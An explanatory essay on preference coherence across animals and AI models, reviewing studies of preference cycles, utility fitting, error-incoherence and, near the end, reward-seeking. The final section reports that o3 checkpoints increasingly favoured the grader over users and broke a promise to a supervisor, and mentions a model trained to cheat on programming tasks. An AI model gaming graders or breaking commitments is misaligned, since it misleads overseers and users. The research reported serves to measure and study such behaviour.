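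The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its choices look consistent in one experiment and circular in another. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, researchers used the same kind of test as Choi and colleagues, varying both the amount and quality of food, and found that the worms chose as if maximising utility. But in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers traced this to the way smells interact within single sensory neurons, so circular preferences can arise in an animal's senses. They had adjusted the doses to find a combination that reliably produced a circle, so we can't tell from this experiment how often worms encounter such combinations in the soil.

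Consistency can also depend on how much an animal has at stake. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between foods more consistently when they were hungry. When she was full, a monkey called Ada made several circular sets of choices. This difference is what we would expect if there is pressure towards coherence, but it may also be that full monkeys don't care much which food they get.

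### Choosing without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with no neurons. It grows towards rich food and avoids light. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a patch of 5% oatmeal in the light. The moulds chose each about equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a patch of 1% oatmeal in the dark. The moulds rarely chose it, since the 3% patch was just as dark and had more food, but they now chose the 3% patch more than three times as often as the 5% patch.

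The moulds' choices between pairs of patches formed a ranking without cycles, but how they treated a patch depended on what else was available. Researchers call this comparative valuation. People do it too. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that adding a third option often changes which of two others they find more attractive. Latty and Beekman suggested that comparative valuation might be universal among living things that make decisions. If so, all these minds would share a departure from the textbook idea of rationality.

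A colony of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants can choose a nest without being influenced by a worse third option, even though single ants are sometimes influenced by one. This is the opposite of Bales's company board, whose members are each consistent but whose votes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Slime moulds can also benefit from comparing options. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit, a task in which a player must sample two sources of reward to find out which is better. The moulds combined information from repeated samples and compared the two sources. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, slime moulds also choose the shorter of two routes to food, and seem to judge by the ratio of the lengths rather than the absolute difference. Humans, other mammals and birds judge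 many quantities this way.

### Why evolution can favour circles

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, uses the biologist Alex Kacelnik's distinction between three senses of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists usually mean that a mind reasons well, economists that it chooses consistently, and biologists that it maximises its fitness, roughly its genetic contribution to later generations. Natural selection favours good reasoning and consistent choice only where they improve fitness.

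Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal can maximise its fitness and still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can happen because an option the animal doesn't take may still insure it against a run of bad luck.

Suppose a bird has time for two hunts but will stop once it catches something. Two kinds of prey are nearby, and both will still be there for the second hunt.

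| Prey | Chance of a catch | Energy if caught |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | 90% | 10 |
| Beetle | 60% | 10 |
| Moth | 30% | 13 |

If the bird has snails and beetles to choose from, it should hunt snails first, because they provide the same energy and are easier to catch. With beetles and moths, hunting beetles twice yields 8.4 units on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 10), while trying for a moth first and then a beetle yields 8.1. But with snails and moths, trying for a moth first yields more than hunting snails twice (10.2 versus 9.9), because the bird will probably catch a snail if it misses the moth. The best policy is therefore to hunt snails before beetles, beetles before moths, and moths before snails.

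The bird is consistently getting as much energy as it can, but an experimenter who recorded only the first hunt would conclude that it had circular preferences. If we treat "a moth, with snails as a backup" and "a moth, with beetles as a backup" as different options, the preferences are no longer circular, as happened when Broome split Maurice's options. The split is reasonable here because the backup affects how much the bird eats.

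A later model is based on time instead of insurance. In the University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, McNamara describes foragers whose prey take different amounts of time to handle and whose current options help predict what will be available soon. Such a forager can maximise its long-term rate of energy gain while preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These models show that natural selection could produce choices like the jays', but not that it did so for either reason.

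Hunger can also make animals' choices look inconsistent when they aren't. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports that adding a poor third option changed which of two others starlings preferred, but only when the researchers let the extra option change how well fed the birds were. A starling's preferences can depend on how hungry it is and still be consistent.

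### Mistakes that save effort

Some choices are real mistakes, but avoiding them might take more effort than it is worth. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a standard called resource rationality, which requires the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the amount of computation needed to make it. On this view, many of the human errors that Stich cited against Davidson may be side effects of sensible shortcuts.

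Suppose a shopper wants a cheaper phone contract. Each contract would save her between nothing and £120 a year, with every amount equally likely, and reading one takes time that she values at £9. The best of n contracts saves her 120 × n/(n + 1) pounds on average, which is £60 for one contract, £80 for two, £90 for three and £96 for four. The third contract is worth reading because it adds £10, but the fourth adds only £6, which is less than the value of her time. Reading three is a good use of her time, even though she will often miss the best contract on the market.

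Critics object that this approach can make any behaviour look optimal. Nobody can observe how much effort thinking takes another person, so a theorist can always assume an amount that fits the behaviour. If the shopper reads only one contract, the theorist can suppose that she finds reading very tiring. Shah's invented utility functions have the same weakness.

To answer this objection, a theorist should first estimate how much the effort of deciding matters to a person, then use that estimate to predict her behaviour in a new situation. If the possible savings double, our shopper should read four contracts. If she still reads only three, the theorist should not be allowed to raise the estimate to fit. The Allais experiments are a partial test of this kind. People are more consistent when the gambles are presented in a format that is easier to think about, which suggests that some violations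 come from saving effort. Violations are also common when the prizes are huge. That would be surprising if the prizes were real, but most were imaginary, so people had little reason to think harder.

Evolutionary explanations also need to be tested. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) found that starlings would accept a lower chance of food if they could learn straight away whether it was coming, even though they could not use the information. In the wild, a bird that learns early that its prey has escaped can stop chasing it and look for other food. If that is why starlings prefer early information, the preference should be much weaker when the information arrives just before the food, because there is little time left to save. The paper tested this prediction and found that starlings did not show the preference when the information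 came late.

Some animals prefer a food source they used when hungry over an equally good one they used when well fed, and one group of biologists proposed a mechanism by which natural selection could have produced this preference. In *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, Halpern and Seeman (2016) designed simpler rules for a creature with limited computing power, and these rules did better in the biologists' own model environment. Halpern and Seeman conclude that anyone who calls such a preference adaptive has to show that it is in some sense better than the simple alternatives.

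### Planning in distant lineages

Apes and some birds can apparently prepare for the future. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans would take a tool away and bring it back to get food, in some cases 14 hours later. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that five ravens could choose a tool, save it and use it many hours later. The last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived about 320 million years ago, and most of its descendants show no sign of this ability, so it probably evolved separately in the two groups.

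Critics point out that the ravens had already learned that the tool led to food. They might have picked the tool because they had come to value it, without thinking about the future. In 2018, Johan Lind showed that a simulated learner with no ability to plan could reproduce many of the results from ravens and apes.

An earlier experiment with scrub-jays, which are in the same family as ravens, is harder to explain this way. Caroline Raby and colleagues kept eight jays overnight in one of two rooms, and the birds learned that they would get breakfast in one but not the other. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them nuts one evening, the jays hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. They had never had the chance to store food there, so past rewards could not have taught them to do this.

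The evidence for planning in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, is more disputed. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported that six cuttlefish would pass up an acceptable meal and wait up to 130 seconds for one they preferred. This takes considerable self-control, but cuttlefish ambush their prey and spend much of their lives waiting, so they may not have to imagine the later meal to wait for it. Divers have also seen octopuses carry coconut shells across the sea floor and shelter under them later. Some researchers consider this planning, while others think it could be a habit like a hermit crab's use of a shell.

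### How many separate cases are there?

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages. If both apes and corvids (the crow family) plan, planning was probably not a fluke of one lineage. Cephalopods would be an especially useful third case, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, when animals had much simpler nervous systems.

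But traits that evolved separately may still rely on the same inherited parts. Octopuses and humans evolved their camera-like eyes independently, yet both detect light with proteins from a shared ancestor. Apes, ravens and octopuses all think with neurons, and all evolved on a planet where animals have to find scattered food and avoid predators. Their similarities may be due to what neurons do easily, or to what helps animals survive on Earth, rather than to anything every capable mind needs.

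Comparative valuation is even more widespread, which makes it harder to tell how many times it evolved independently. Slime moulds and animals split more than a billion years ago. Comparing options may have evolved many times because it is a good way to choose, or both groups may have inherited it from a single-celled ancestor that already moved towards food. Only repeated evolution would give us much reason to expect it on another planet. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* considers whether organisms with and without neurons have converged on similar ways of making decisions, but leaves the question open.

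Bacteria, grasses and jellyfish have had as long as apes to evolve planning, and they have thrived without it. Natural selection therefore doesn't push every lineage towards planning. But none of these organisms is capable in the broad sense, so their success doesn't show that a highly capable mind could manage without planning.

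## Do AI models have more consistent preferences as they become more capable?

AI models allow a more direct test of whether consistency rises with capability, because researchers can put the same questions to models of very different ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer from each pair shown, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They concluded that larger, more capable models have more coherent preferences. Later studies have also found that preference cycles become rarer in more capable models, but other kinds of inconsistency do not decline as reliably.

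### Fitting utilities to choices

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues usually asked it ten times in each order. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average, μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the square root equals 1, a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

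Suppose a model chooses a furnished apartment over a kayak in 17 of 20 answers (85%), and a kayak over $10 in 14 of 20 (70%). For simplicity, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. The 85% then requires a utility gap of about 1.04, and the 70% a gap of about 0.52. If we set the utility of $10 at 0, the kayak is worth 0.52 and the apartment 1.56. With these utilities, the model should choose the apartment over the $10 about 94% of the time, or in about 19 of 20 answers. If it usually chose the $10 instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no utilities could fit all three pairs.

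When there are hundreds of outcomes, researchers use a computer to find the utilities that best fit a sample of the model's choices, then check how well these utilities predict its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected trios of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as an expected utility maximiser would. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

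### Fewer cycles, for several possible reasons

Cycles may become rarer because larger models answer more decisively. Suppose a model has a stable ranking but picks the lower-ranked option by mistake 10% of the time. Its answers about any three outcomes will form a cycle 9% of the time. If it makes mistakes only 1% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%, although its ranking hasn't changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive. This makes them easier to predict, but a model can become more decisive without resolving a conflict between two aims, which Grace's gym assistant would have to do.

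A forced choice also can't show that a model's preferences are complete. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album will choose one, even if they have a preferential gap between the two. When two options were close, some models kept giving the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and the utilities they estimate fit the data better when they count such answers as an even split. But a preferential gap could produce the same answers. A researcher could distinguish indifference from a gap by adding a dollar to one of the options.

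In one respect, larger models moved away from textbook consistency. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, the larger models' choices more closely fit hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. This pattern, which people tend to show too, can make a model's choices more predictable but less consistent over time. For example, someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, but then take the $1,000 when the year is up instead of waiting another month.

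The 23 models are also far from independent. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If people's writing expresses fairly consistent preferences, a model that imitates it well could acquire that consistency without any pressure to avoid losses.

### One ranking or several?

Models might answer differently if their choices had consequences. To test this, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. As with hypothetical choices, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences, although the trend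 was weaker without the models that strongly favoured an option because of its position.

Cycles were also rare when models chose between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), scores for transitivity ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's most advanced models and one large Llama model. But as with the slime moulds, the models' choice between two options depended on which other options were available.

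The remaining cycles could be random mistakes by models that each have a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this by asking seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model has one ranking and its mistakes are equally random for every item, its choices should be most consistent between items that are far apart in the ranking. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule too often for chance to explain.

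For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose who should die in a car accident, it tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Neither Chawla and colleagues' rule nor Mazeika and colleagues' slightly more flexible formula, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others, can produce this pattern.

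Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it switched between several consistent rankings. Its combined answers could then form a cycle for the same reason that the votes of Bales's company board did. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings had no simple relationship to model size. The larger of two Gemma models needed one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes, while the smaller one needed about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes. If this account is right, a model could seem coherent in one conversation and follow a different ranking in the next.

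### Climbing a ladder

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to fit utilities to a fixed list of outcomes. Someone who prefers a mended roof to a new bicycle should usually still choose the roof if the repair is even better. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used an AI model to write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. They kept the 100 ladders that passed a series of checks, including whether another AI model could put the rungs in the intended order.

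They then compared every rung with each of the same 30 alternatives 20 times. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven rungs of one ladder beat one alternative. A curve passes the strict monotonicity test if it never falls. For example, a curve with 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 wins out of 20 passes, but it would fail if the 13 were a 9.

The table shows the share of curves that passed for three sizes of the same model, with and without reasoning (letting the model work through the question before it answers).

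| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the full model without it. Larger models did not always do better, since Mini beat the full model in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small models' preferences more coherent.

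There is other evidence that reasoning helps. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), as described by the economist Andrews in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), found that models often violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but did so much less when they reasoned for longer. Reasoning doesn't help every model on every test, though. When Ajayi and colleagues turned it on for GLM-4.5, the model's score on the ladders fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

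### How much does the ladder test punish noise?

Each curve has six steps from one rung to the next, and a fall at any step fails the whole curve. If every step had an independent 92% chance of not falling, only about 61% of curves would pass. The average score across all the models and settings was 59.5%, so a typical model may have got more than nine steps in ten right. A drop from 10 wins out of 20 on one rung to 9 on the next counts as a failure, just as a complete reversal does.

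The models score much better on less strict measures. When a model compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one about 97% of the time. On average, a curve that moved in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in win rates, although this measure also gives credit to curves that fall steadily. Allowing for noise also matters in studies of humans and animals. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that their choices have passed tests of transitivity that allow for random variation.

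But chance probably doesn't explain all the failures. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer each time, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. So a fall from one rung to the next is more likely to come from a change in wording than from chance. They also describe a check that counts only falls too large for chance to explain, but they don't report its results.

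The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that rejected an outcome 20 times out of 20 on every rung would pass, because its curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were unusually flat. Only 58% of them had a statistically clear trend in the right direction, the lowest share of any model. Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

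The ladders are therefore good evidence that models are less consistent than the count of cycles suggests. They are weaker evidence that capability makes no difference, because only one model family appeared in three sizes.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

Even a model with a perfectly consistent ranking might not care about getting the outcomes it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. When outcomes differed only in how many people or animals would be saved, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number. This result is much tidier than those from the ladders, perhaps because numbers are easier to compare than descriptions and because fitting smooths out small falls.

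Zhou and Ackerman then told the models they were entering a competition, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. They took this outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The models wrote essays, summaries of research proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Three other AI models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been on offer.

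The table shows how often the judges preferred the work produced under the first condition in each row, leaving out ties. A result of 50% means the condition made no difference.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
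| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The success of direct urging shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Without that comparison, the first result might only have meant that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable difference when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was larger, or when the models could reason before writing their essays.

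The experiment separates ranking outcomes from being motivated by them. A film critic can rank a hundred films without being willing to make an effort to see any of them. We would say the critic wanted to see a film if the chance to see it changed what they did, for example by making them finish work early. Similarly, a model's ranking shows what it will choose when asked, but a goal should also affect what it does to bring the outcome about. A model can therefore have coherent preferences over outcomes without being an agent that pursues them.

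This also affects the argument from exploitation, because a money pump works only on an agent that gives something up to get what it prefers. A model that won't make any extra effort for its favourite outcome may lose little from a cycle in its ranking, so the pressure to remove the cycle may be weak.

One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor, as many people wouldn't. But they can't simply have ignored the sponsor's plans, because they did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose, so this result may be due to that training rather than to the models' own rankings. It still shows that the consequences of success can sometimes affect how well a model does a task.

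Preferences could also affect behaviour other than effort. In an earlier study that Zhou and Ackerman mention, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Wang and colleagues' models also had clear preferences about which tasks to take on. So a model's ranking may be a better guide to what it will select or recommend than to how hard it will work.

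Preferences fitted to a model's answers can fail to predict its choices in a new setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether such preferences predicted what models did in the last round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive.

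### Training a model to be coherent

Andrews proposes using the axioms of rationality to train models as well as to test them. The theorems behind these axioms establish that an agent's choices satisfy the axioms if and only if some set of goals or beliefs could explain them. A developer can therefore look for contradictions among a model's own answers without knowing which answers are correct. Andrews suggests measuring how serious the contradictions are and subtracting a penalty during training. Some axioms, such as continuity, can't be tested on a finite list of choices, so he uses later theorems designed for limited data.

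One penalty is for inconsistent beliefs. The bettor who was 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain was certain to lose 20p on tickets with a total face value of £2, so the penalty would be 0.1. Someone who was 60% confident of rain and 40% confident of no rain would get no penalty.

Another penalty measures inconsistent spending in the same way as the study of Dutch households, so Anna, who scored 0.8, would get a penalty of 0.2. A third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances, and the test is whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all its decisions. Andrews knows of nobody who has tried this test on language models.

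Andrews emphasises that a model that incurs no penalties could still have terrible goals and absurd beliefs. He therefore recommends using the penalties alongside other kinds of training.

Experiments suggest that training can make models more coherent, but they support different claims about universality. In some that Andrews cites, researchers trained models specifically to give consistent probabilities, and the models improved, which shows that developers can make models more coherent if they want to. In another, researchers rewarded a model for forecasting events accurately, and its forecasts also became more consistent. This is better evidence for the selection claim, because the consistency was a by-product of training for accuracy.

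Developers can also change what a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to copy the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

If a future model is almost perfectly consistent, anyone using it to predict how other minds behave will need to know how its developers trained it. If they penalised contradictions, the model's consistency will support the engineering claim but provide little evidence about aliens, or about AI systems whose developers made no such effort. Its consistency might also be limited to the kinds of question used in training. A penalty for contradictory answers also gives a model no obvious reason to work harder for the outcomes it ranks highest.

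## Do more capable AI systems pursue goals more consistently?

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still work towards them erratically. To see whether it pursues a goal steadily, researchers have to watch it attempt the same task many times, and its failures can be more informative than its successes. We may suspect a motive if a clerk sends out fifty wrong invoices that all overcharge by the same amount, but if some are too high and others too low, the clerk is probably just careless.

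*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to examine whether very capable AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The idea came from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. Four people listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single consistent set of goals could explain what each one did. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

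Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot. The raters were all researchers he knew, and they largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken goals that are hard to identify for a lack of consistent goals. For example, a fox carrying a glove might seem less coherent than a limpet clamping down when touched because the fox's goal is harder to identify.

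### Two ways to be wrong

To replace opinions with measurements, Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a task into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its separate answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

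Suppose we ask two models, four times each, how many days a building job will take. The right answer is 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 98, 114, 98, 114 |
| Average answer | 110 | 106 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 36 |
| Variance | 0 | 64 |
| Error | 100 | 100 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.64 |

Although the two models have the same error, a builder who knew their records could correct model A by subtracting ten days, but could not make model B reliable with any such adjustment.

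For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the split based on the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Let y be the right answer, f the model's probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ the average of those probabilities over many attempts, taken on a logarithmic scale. Then

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term replaces squared bias and the second replaces variance. Suppose a question has two options. One model gives the right answer a probability of 30% every time, while another gives it 90% on half its attempts and 10% on the other half. Both have an average error of about 1.20. The first model's error is all bias, but 0.51 of the second model's error is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.42.

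### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, on models that are now well behind the best. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software. For the repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that result with a perfect one, in which every test passes.

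In every setting, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4, for instance, answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every attempt. Hägele and colleagues did not test why this happens, but they note that variation usually accumulates over a long sequence unless something corrects it.

The results for size varied with the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, since models tended to reason longer about harder questions. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy.

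Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers become less scattered. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 20. The larger model has less than a third of the error and half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.67 rather than 0.40 because squared bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

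Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

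Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. If model B's answers about the building job were independent, averaging four at a time would cut its variance from 64 to 16 and its error-incoherence from 0.64 to about 0.31. But an agent cannot average its attempts once it has acted on one, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

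### What scattered errors say about goals

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the finding about length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. They split attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, even though both halves were about equally accurate.

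This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but confusion might still cause both the long reasoning and the varied answers. Some questions may also have one answer that a model can reach quickly and several that it can reach only through a long argument. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly more consistent, so length alone probably doesn't make the answers vary.

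A more basic problem is that consistent errors need not come from a wrong goal. A pupil who thinks 7 × 8 is 54 will make the same mistake every time without wanting to be wrong. The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks in the valley experiment were biased because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming for a different destination.

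A system can also make scattered errors while pursuing a goal. An average chess player who plays a grandmaster every week will lose in a different way each time, despite trying to win every game. A model trying to repair a program may likewise break something different on each attempt. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether a system has goals, although it indicates how predictable the system's mistakes will be.

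The critique also objects that error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance and ignores the total amount of error. A system with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand hardly ever goes wrong, but its error-incoherence is close to 1 because nearly all its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, which is the score for perfect coherence.

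In a reply to the critique, someone who worked on the study agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the study did not measure, namely how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. A later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

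Consistency within an attempt is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal than consistency across attempts. A family might choose a different city for its holiday every year, but each year the flight, hotel and museum tickets are all for that year's city. Similarly, a language model could choose a different plan each time it started a task and then carry out each plan competently.

The critique calls the evidence about size mixed at best. It notes that in the Gemma 3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions. In a blog summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", and call the effect of length their most robust finding. The study therefore gives little support to the view that greater capability makes minds less coherent, or that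 it reliably makes them more coherent.

Hägele and colleagues add a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each of its states leads to the next according to some rule, and systems that optimise one fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all dynamical systems. The critique replies that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small part, yet language models write it all the time because developers train them to. Manheim's count of possible preferences is a weak guide to real minds for the same reason.

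### Does training favour a single aim?

For most of these tasks, the study's score matched what people wanted, such as a correct answer or working software. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers instead trained a model on a badly chosen objective, its answers would scatter less and meet the objective better as it became more capable. Most of the remaining error would then come from the difference between the objective and what the developers wanted, so the model would fail very consistently.

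Such an error could arise in reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its users want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour does not show which of these it learned as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming, while users or developers preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared the programs that the two copies wrote:

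Grader gap = (share using the style when the grader rewards it) − (share using the style when the grader rewards the alternative)

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and its users would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its users would have a negative gap. The method resembles moving the balloon to see whether the triangle follows, except that the researchers change only the model's belief about where the balloon is.

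Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. The training had therefore done more than make the model generally more deferential to authority.

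The researchers also gave the model a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version, so it was not simply less honest. The single aim of pleasing the grader explains both of its results better than a general tendency to lie or to tell the truth.

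*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, reports results that give some reason to trust the method. The researchers trained three models to favour users, the grader or the developer's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. They also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Its average gap on one feature of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

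The evidence on growth during training is narrower. It comes from a single run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do only in some situations. A model might try to satisfy a grader when writing software but not in ordinary conversation. Their definition covers both a model that pursues high scores for their own sake and one that uses them to protect some other aim. These two models could behave very differently once the grading stopped.

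### Why varied training might matter

A model can get high scores without taking the grader into account. For instance, it might learn to skip difficult tests without detecting that it is being scored. But this habit helps only with certain tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any graded task.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

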